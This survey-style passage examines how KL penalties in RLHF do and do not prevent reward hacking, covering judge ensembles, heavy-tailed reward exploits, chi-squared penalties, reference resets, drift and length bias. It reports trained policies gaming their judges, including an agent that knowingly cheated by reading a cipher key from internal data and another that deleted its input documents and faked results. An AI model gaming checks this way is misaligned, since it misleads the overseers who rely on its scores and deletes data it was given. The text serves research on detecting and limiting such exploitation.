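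Reward model ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. None eliminated reward hacking. For example, policies trained for helpfulness still overused stock answer formats that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly.

Ensembles of AI judges can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school mathematics from the combined verdicts of several language models. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while the policy's true accuracy fell.

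### Where a penalty did help

Some recent experiments show a clear benefit from a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the answers in some runs, while in others a program checked them and also rewarded correct formatting.

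| Reward | Policy size | Accuracy before training | After training, no penalty | After training, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The largest effect is for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with an AI judge. Without a penalty, it ended training almost unable to solve the problems, and with one it gained 18 percentage points over its starting model. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the table compares policies at the end of training. Even a penalty that only stops a run early can make a very large difference if the unpenalised run has gone far past its peak. With the program, which is much harder to exploit, the smaller policy did about eight points worse with the penalty than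 without it, and the larger one did about the same.

Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by early stopping. The policies learned to follow general instructions from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 nano also judged the results. Every run, with or without a penalty, stopped early based on its win rate in training. The penalty still raised the final win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% with 3 billion. If the penalty only acted as early stopping, these gaps should have been small, provided the stopping rule picked good snapshots.

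Resetting the reference model during training can also change the relationship between KL and quality. When a one-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise Reddit posts, runs with resets had more gold reward at a given KL from the starting model than runs with any fixed β. Their best win rate against human-written summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for a well-tuned fixed penalty. For a Qwen policy of 1.5 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, at 82.0% and 82.5%. Gold reward can therefore depend on the training method as well as KL, so a curve measured for one method may be wrong for another.

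## When KL levels off while the judge is exploited

A policy can exploit the judge even when its KL curve is flat. People naturally read a flat curve as a sign of safe learning because it suggests that the policy has reached the limit of its constraint and, whatever it has learned, is still close to a model they already trust.

### The case for trusting a plateau

Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the KL penalty as keeping the policy's answers similar to those in the reward model's training data. If KL has stopped growing, the answers are no longer moving away from that data, so the reward model should not be getting less reliable.

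*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL above 15 as a sign of reward hacking and recommends a controller that holds KL near 6 as the first defence.

Experiments also show that a KL penalty can prevent a large drop in true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and measured true reward with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy did much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one.

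These comparisons show that some constraint is better than none, but not that the judge is reliable at the KL where a run levels off. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, policies hacked the judge at every penalty weight.

### Distance without direction

KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, regardless of which answers became more likely. If the reference policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, the optimal policy under a KL penalty favours the one the judge scores higher. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, a lead of 0.2 points makes that answer about 55 times as likely as the other, even if it is actually worse.

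He, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this point about image generators in *GARDO*. When they rewarded a generator for legible text, it learned to produce readable signs in noisy, unrealistic pictures. They conclude that only samples with untrustworthy scores need a penalty. Their method flags samples that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. In their experiments, penalising roughly the most suspicious 10% was enough to prevent hacking.

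A policy can also switch from good answers to overrated ones without any net change in KL. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80%. A is correct, and B is wrong but stated confidently. The judge scores A, B and C at 3, 4 and 1, while their true quality is 3, 0 and 1.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
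| Reference | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Start of plateau | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| End of plateau | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.78 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

KL is the same at both ends of the plateau because the reference policy produces A and B equally often. During a gradual switch, KL would dip partway through unless other probabilities also changed. Nobody would notice the dip on a noisy curve averaged over thousands of prompts that switch at different times.

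With a fixed β, this kind of switch can happen only before the run reaches its optimum. If KL is flat and the proxy reward is rising, the penalised reward is rising too, so the policy is still changing. This is possible in most runs because they earn less than the maximum reward achievable at their KL. The policy can lower its KL by undoing changes that earned no reward, then use that KL to exploit the judge. If both curves are flat, the policy may have settled, possibly on answers like B.

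When two answers have the same score, the best policy keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. This matters when a judge can't distinguish genuine solutions from fake ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. Suppose a program accepts both genuine solutions, which the reference policy gives 20% of the time, and hacks, which it gives 5% of the time. As β shrinks, the best policy approaches a perfect score at a KL of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. At every β, one in five of its accepted answers is a hack.

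Keeping the reference policy's mix helps if training would otherwise favour hacks, but it can do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made hacks rarer among the accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

KL weights each answer by how often the policy gives it, so a very rare answer adds little to the KL, even if the reference policy almost never gives it. That answer can still dominate the average reward if its score is large enough.

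*Catastrophic Goodhart* relies on such answers to prove that heavy-tailed scores allow any average reward at almost no KL. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

The proof builds the policy directly. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, leaving the relative frequencies of answers on each side of the threshold unchanged. Those answers score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost is approximately

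KL ≈ (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P_ref(score above t)]

With a heavy tail, −ln P_ref grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability t^(−2). They then score above one million with probability one in a trillion. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time makes them a billion times more likely. This adds 0.001 · ln(10⁹), or 0.021 nats, to its KL, and the small drop in the probability of everything else subtracts about 0.001, so the total is about 0.02 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 1,000 points, while the KL penalty at β = 0.05 is a thousandth of a point.

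The table compares this tail with two thinner ones. In each case the policy gains at least about 1,000 points on average, either by giving answers that score above one million 0.1% of the time or by giving answers that score above ten billion once in ten million times.

| Reference probability of a score above t | KL with a threshold of one million | KL with a threshold of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
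| t^(−2), heavy | 0.02 | 0.000003 |
| e^(−√t), heavy | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| e^(−t), light | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, moving to rarer and more extreme answers doesn't reduce the KL needed for each further gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that with any light tail, a given KL allows only a limited reward.

In the heavy-tailed cases, almost all the policy's answers are like the reference policy's, so average quality hardly changes unless the rare exceptions are extremely good or bad. The logged reward would be enormous, while KL would stay flat near zero.

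Kwa and colleagues' evidence that real reward models are mostly light-tailed comes from two models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a policy that starts from a chat model is unlikely to write random tokens.

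They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and the Llama model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. Choosing good answers from the Llama model's ordinary output would raise the reward far more at the same KL.

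The extreme form of this failure is probably not what goes wrong in most RLHF runs. It can't occur with a pass-or-fail check or a judge that grades from 0 to 10, because those scores are bounded. It is a greater danger when rewards have no natural limit, as with trading profits. Clipping the rewards removes the extreme values, but it also removes the incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

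With heavy-tailed errors, even a controller that holds KL at a target might not protect quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. To gain reward at a fixed KL, it can make its hacks more extreme and offset the added KL by hacking less often or letting quality slip. Once the average reward is large, they argue, letting quality slip gains much more reward than hacking less often. This is a conjecture they have not tested.

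### Change concentrated in a few places

The KL on a plot is an average over prompts, so it can stay flat even when KL changes a lot on a few of them. Suppose a run has settled at 10 nats on each of 1,000 prompts. If KL then falls to 9 nats on 990 prompts and rises to 109 on the other ten, the average is still 10.

The same applies to tokens. A 1,000-token answer reaches 10 nats if every token contributes 0.01, but also if 20 tokens contribute 0.5 each and the rest nothing. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics produces a pattern close to the second. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on verifiable rewards. In one version, more than 83% of token positions had nearly the same probabilities as before training, and in the other more than 98% did.

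The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. When the team let the original model write the answers but took a small fraction of the tokens from a trained model, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased the gains. These changes were useful, but a policy could learn a bad habit the same way, for instance by changing the few words that determine whether it admits doubt.

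*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows a policy exploiting its reward under a hard limit on KL. A language model played a teacher in a chat with a simulated student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it for positive replies from the student. The researchers built the policy so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

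The teacher learned to say nothing. A silent turn tends to get an empty reply, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Short turns also left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so further silent turns added almost no KL. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained model's to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

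Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget, which lowered the average KL per token. The teacher was silent about as often as before with the 10-nat budget and more often with the 20-nat budget. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

They also explain why a model trained on human conversations would leave such a loophole. Ten nats of KL is enough to make something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations happen every time. Real teachers almost certainly go silent like this less often than that. But a model that imitates people can't rule out every simple pattern it has never seen, so it makes silence more probable than it is among real teachers. A policy can therefore have a low KL from the model and still behave very differently from the people the model imitates.

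### Penalising chi-squared divergence instead

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

Each time the policy gives an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely, that answer adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to KL but 999 to chi-squared. In the power-law example, KL is 0.02 nats and chi-squared is about one million.

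*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a family of divergences that includes ln(1 + χ²) also limits the reward gain for many heavy tails, including e^(−√t) but not the power law. Because open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, the researchers tested this with artificially stretched scores and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model. In both tests, these stronger penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

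Chi-squared has the same problem with direction as KL, since it is also equal at both ends of the plateau in the example with answers A and B. The best policy under a chi-squared limit multiplies each answer's reference probability by the amount its score exceeds a threshold, and drops answers below the threshold. If two answers with equal reference probability exceed the threshold by 2 and 3 points, the second becomes 1.5 times as likely as the first. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, it would become about 485 million times as likely. An overrated answer still gains probability under the chi-squared limit, but much less than under the KL penalty.

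For tasks with many steps, the second part of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal is to penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In their simulated example, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

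Their method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a chi-squared divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

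For typical RLHF runs, the bound is too loose to help. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.999, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 6.6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. With normally distributed scores, the proxy gain at 10 nats is at most 4.5 standard deviations.

The penalty can still work where the guarantee does not apply. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in four simulated environments besides RLHF, with five random seeds each. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best penalty weight, where higher is better.

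| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the glucose environment, most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy rather than actions. Chi-squared on actions did no better than KL on actions, while KL on occupancy scored −48.9, close to the best result.

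A chatbot that gives a single answer has only one situation per prompt, the prompt itself, so comparing occupancy changes nothing. Only the switch from KL to chi-squared matters, and in the RLHF experiment it raised true reward from 16.81 to 16.94. That gain is smaller than the spread between seeds in the KL runs. Tang and Munos suggest that differences of this kind can be small because different divergences behave alike when a policy has barely moved. Comparing occupancy may matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

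The method has its own drawbacks. Nobody can compute occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original method trained this network too little, and that the policy still visited situations the reference policy never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced those visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng also object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

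Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy for the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. In the same units as before, the guaranteed gain becomes

r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared of 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5, because it doesn't penalise movement needed to earn the proxy reward. However, planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, and a developer still has to guess r.

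Any penalty of this kind also keeps the policy close to its reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that such methods get close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough.

### What a flat KL rules out, and how to find exploitation

A finite KL does rule some things out. If the reference policy never gives an answer, neither can the policy. More generally, if the reference policy gives some kind of answer with probability q, the policy can give it with a probability of at most

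(KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

If the reference policy gives each token of a particular 200-token answer a probability of one half, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats can produce that answer at most 7.7% of the time. For the string that Kwa and colleagues found, the limit is 0.8%. A correctly measured plateau at 10 nats is therefore good evidence that the policy has not collapsed into repeating one long piece of gibberish.

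The limit doesn't constrain common behaviour. If the reference policy does something in at least one answer in 22,000, the trained policy can do it in every answer with a KL of 10 nats or less. Flattery, padding and invented references are probably all that common, and judges tend to overrate them.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists rising reward with KL inside its limit as a failure that the usual training metrics can't reveal. To look for it, a developer can save a snapshot at the start of the plateau and measure the KL from that snapshot to later policies. In the example with A and B, both policies are 0.78 nats from the reference but 0.90 nats from each other. If the KL from the snapshot keeps growing, the policy is still changing even though its KL from the reference is flat, but some of that growth may be harmless.

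People or a held-out judge can test for exploitation by comparing answers from the two snapshots. If they increasingly prefer the earlier answers while the training judge's scores keep rising, the policy is exploiting the judge within its KL budget. The comparison should include the prompts where KL or the score has risen most, because a random sample could miss a change confined to one prompt in a hundred. Plotting the median score next to the mean also helps. In the heavy-tailed example, the mean rises by at least about 1,000 points while the median barely moves.

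## When KL keeps growing without exploitation

KL can keep growing without reward hacking when the task calls for answers that the starting model rarely gives. On such tasks, a fixed alarm level, such as the 15 nats that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats as a sign of reward hacking, produces false alarms.

### Tasks that require a long move

Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90%. Whatever the algorithm, KL on that problem must then be at least

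0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, the minimum KL is 12.1 nats. A real policy's KL is higher, because these figures assume that only the success rate changes. If the policy also learns a new reasoning style that adds 0.02 nats per token, KL rises by another 40 nats over a 2,000-token answer.

When a program checks the answers correctly, a rising reward means rising accuracy, and a large KL shows only how much the policy had to change. In the OLMo 2 7B run in Lambert's course, for example, KL rose and then fluctuated as the reward climbed. The run had no KL penalty, and it started from a base model that had been trained only to continue text, without the usual examples of good answers. Such a model has a lot to learn, probably including how to format an answer so that the checking program can find it.

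### Recipes without a penalty

Several developers now train reasoning models and agents without penalising distance from the starting model. Z.ai, for example, removed the KL term from the reasoning stage of training for its open model GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026).

Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 somewhat differently. Its loss fits the log ratio between the new and the latest policy to the reward, which works like a KL penalty towards the latest policy. This restrains each step but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, so under either account KL from the starting model can keep growing.

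*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe for training agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Early runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. The decision is easier to understand given how they chose the final model. They evaluated the policy every 100 steps and kept the snapshot that did best on a separate benchmark, so a late collapse would do little harm and there was less reason to guard against it.

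In the first version of the recipe, training raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 41.9% to 57.2%. The model also improved on two kinds of task outside its training data, from 44.0% to 53.5% on a set of real software bugs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. A policy that had only learned to exploit its training checks would be unlikely to improve on both.

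### Why attention has moved to the sampler

Long agent tasks magnify the mismatch between sampler and trainer. In *Tmax*, an agent can make 64 tool calls and write 65,536 tokens, and generation continues while the trainer works, so the answers in a batch can be several updates old. Small differences between the generation and training software also compound. If the trainer put every token's probability 0.1% too high, it would overstate the probability of a 30,000-token sequence by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

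A penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't address the software mismatch, which is present at the first step, when KL from the starting model is zero. Developers instead exclude the tokens on which sampler and trainer disagree most. GLM-5's trainer drops a token if the ratio of the two probabilities is below one half or above two. Ivison and colleagues use DPPO, which sets a limit of 0.1 on the difference between the probabilities.

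The two rules can give different results. If a token's probability is 0.0001 in the sampler and 0.0003 in the trainer, the ratio is 3 but the difference is negligible, so only GLM-5's rule excludes it. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.65, the ratio is only 1.3 but the difference is 0.15, which exceeds only DPPO's limit. Neither rule limits how far the policy moves from the starting model over a whole run, so KL from that model can keep growing in a numerically sound run. KL can also be small in a run that is about to collapse.

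### Resetting the reference

Other developers keep the penalty but move the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* describes NVIDIA's version, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems, with rewards from programs and β at 0.0001. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first of eight runs. NVIDIA reset the reference and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. At later stages it also added data, changed the reward or sampled more answers per prompt, so the effect of the later resets is harder to isolate.

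The usual explanation, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) repeats, is that KL from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. The survey's formula makes this hard to accept for β = 0.0001. The reward term weights each token by its advantage, which is typically around 1 in size. The penalty's weight is β · (π_ref/π − 1), which stays below 0.0001 in size for any token that has become more likely. To match an advantage of 1, a token must have become about 10,000 times less likely than under the reference. The penalty could still matter if a few tokens become that unlikely, or if the advantages in a batch largely cancel while the small penalty terms add up. But some of the improvement may come from restarting the optimiser.

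Huang and colleagues give a different reason why a fixed reference can stall training, even with a perfect judge. They construct a task where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic policy-gradient method steadily raises average reward by moving the policy towards answers that are merely good, while the best answer becomes exponentially rare. The gradient that would bring the best answer back nearly vanishes, so reward plateaus for an exponentially long time.

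A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to be nearly perfect, and KL changes little as the policy loses an answer until that answer is almost gone. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and move the policy a short way, and these moves add up over the stages. The guarantees cover simplified policies built on frozen features, so they don't establish that full language models behave the same way.

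*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, with a learned reward model, more training steps between resets gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward.

A reset starts a new KL curve, measured from a different model, so neither the height nor the slope of the curve can be compared across it. Suppose two stages each end at 8 nats, and the changes are small enough for KL to grow with the square of distance. The policy is then about 32 nats from the starting model if both stages moved it in the same direction, about 16 if the directions were unrelated, and close to zero if the second stage undid the first.

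A reset also makes the penalised reward jump. At β = 0.05, resetting at 10 nats raises it by 0.5 points without changing any answers. NVIDIA also tended to reset after KL spikes or drops in validation scores, so the curves break where a reader would want them to be continuous. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the original model and logging a second KL curve against it, which requires one more model evaluation per answer.

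### Drift that the score ignores

KL can grow without changing the reward. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the reference policy gives each of them 20% of the time. A policy that gives each solution half the time has a KL of 0.92 nats, and one that always gives the first has a KL of 1.61 nats. Both get a perfect score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with β at zero the objective depends only on the expected reward, not on the starting model, so both policies do equally well under it.

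Chance can move a policy from one solution to the other. If a batch happens to contain more of one solution, the optimiser reinforces it more, and the next batch will probably contain even more of it. Without a penalty, nothing restores the balance.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect-scoring policy with the lowest KL, which here is the even split. Real training uses small samples, and an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others, so the policy can drift further. The later part of the OLMo curve may show this drift, but two curves are not enough to confirm it.

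### Growth that costs old skills

Drift can damage abilities that the training task doesn't use, even when the training score doesn't fall. *RL's Razor* reports that KL on the new task predicts this forgetting, with a fitted curve explaining 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). Lambert quotes the figure in a discussion of language models, but it comes from a three-layer network.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught this network to tell even from odd handwritten digits and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so networks could be equally accurate and still differ in KL. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL whether the networks were trained by reinforcement learning or on supervised examples. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting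 much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure.

The same researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, where R² was 0.71. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised training to similar accuracy reduced them much more. They attribute the difference to sampling, because a policy that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to where it started.

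The KL in these results also runs in the opposite direction from the one in a training log. It averages over the starting model's answers, so it rises sharply when the policy almost stops giving an answer that the starting model often gave. If an answer drops from 20% to 0.01% and the others keep their proportions, the logged KL is 0.22 nats, while the KL in *RL's Razor* is 1.34 nats. In the small network, the logged direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

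*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser connection. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and lost performance was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. Both studies pool supervised training with reinforcement learning, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the methods. This makes it a weak guide to how much a single reinforcement learning run forgets as its KL grows. In his textbook, Lambert recommends estimating forgetting from KL on the new task, but running a few of the old benchmarks is more reliable.

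Training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, so Z.ai guards against such losses in GLM-5's last stage by training the policy to imitate snapshots from the earlier stages. The policy writes an answer, and each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the snapshot's probability to the policy's. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is minus the KL from the policy to the snapshot. *GLM-5* thus drops the KL term from an earlier stage but in effect makes KL the whole objective of the last one, with better models as the reference.

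### Checks that a policy can fool

A program that grades solutions is only as reliable as its tests. After their first experiments, Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, audit their 14,601 training tasks. The audit found that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% left the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found no fault in only 7.7%. The gains on software bugs and mathematics came from training on these tasks before the repairs, so weak checks don't inevitably ruin a policy, though they leave plenty of room for reward hacking.

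The trained model sometimes cheated. In one task, it was supposed to recover a cipher's key by analysis, but it read the key from the program's internal data, described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the result anyway. In another, it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored 0 on the benchmark, but a weaker check in training could have rewarded them.

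A verifiable reward is a good reason to be less suspicious of growing KL, but how much less depends on how hard the checks are to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with program-checked rewards on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Faulty checks can also encourage policies to write longer answers. Rewards of 0 or 1 don't always come from programs, either. Some of GLM-5's pass-or-fail rewards for reasoning come from judge models.

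### Separating benign growth from exploitation

When KL growth is benign, the policy also does better on checks it has never trained against, such as hidden unit tests or a new set of problems. A developer can compare snapshots from before and after the growth, as on a plateau. If training reward has risen but results on the new checks have worsened, that points to exploitation. If neither has changed, the growth may be neutral, and the developer can rerun the old benchmarks to see whether other skills have declined.

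The developer can test how much of the drift the score depends on by continuing a copy of the run with a small KL penalty, using an estimator that gives the right gradient. The penalty should gradually undo changes that earn no reward, so KL should fall while the score stays about the same. The remaining KL comes mostly from changes that earn reward. These can include exploits, so the developer still has to read some of the answers.

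## What answer length reveals

Answer length is often the first visible change when a policy drifts. Many judges score longer answers higher, and writing more is easy to learn. The policy only has to lower the probability of ending its answer at each point where it could stop, which requires no new knowledge or style.

Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. A policy that halves this chance and changes nothing else averages 200 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.31 nats. Nobody would notice that increase on a KL curve that runs to tens of nats, but the average on the length curve doubles. Logging length also requires no extra computation, because the trainer has to count the tokens anyway.

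Answers can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the judge. Some trainers average the loss in a way that weakens the correction of long wrong answers, and on hard problems longer reasoning may work better. The length curve can look the same in all these cases, so each cause needs its own test.

### A judge that pays for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain in RLHF came from length. They used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models on web questions, technical questions and assistant conversations. They sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared the average scores within each band. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each band, estimates the gain that didn't come from longer answers.

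| Task | Average length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Share of gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| Conversations | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% is a rough figure because few answers from before and after training on web questions fell into the same length bands. With a KL coefficient three times as large, the lengths overlapped more, but the share was still only 15%.

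Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the task. Policies trained on this formula beat their starting models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks. Policies trained on the learned reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%.

The language models that judged these comparisons may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On web questions, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, the win rates were 53%, 58% and 51%.

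"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" traced most of the bias toward longer answers to the reward models. The preferred answer in the training data was the longer one only 56% to 63% of the time, but the reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average answer to web questions from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed length on the other two tasks.

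Balancing the training comparisons for length worked well for technical questions. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than its starting model, at 148 tokens, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. For conversations, balancing only lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

### What length correction changed

Later reward models often correct for length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) mentions a design with two outputs, which separates length from preference. Such corrections rarely remove the link between score and length completely. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several corrected models, and even the best had a correlation of 0.468 between the two, although some of that may be justified if the longer answers were better.

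Other corrections go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to counter verbosity, did worse when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Developers can run this test on their own reward model before using it in training.

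If a length correction leaves the score favoring shorter or longer answers, the policy's answers will shift in that direction. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned score that was lower for longer answers, even among correct answers to the same problem. Without a correction, the policy's answers became 35% shorter during training. With three progressively stronger corrections, their length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%.

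Penalising length can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. The answers got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. In runs without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

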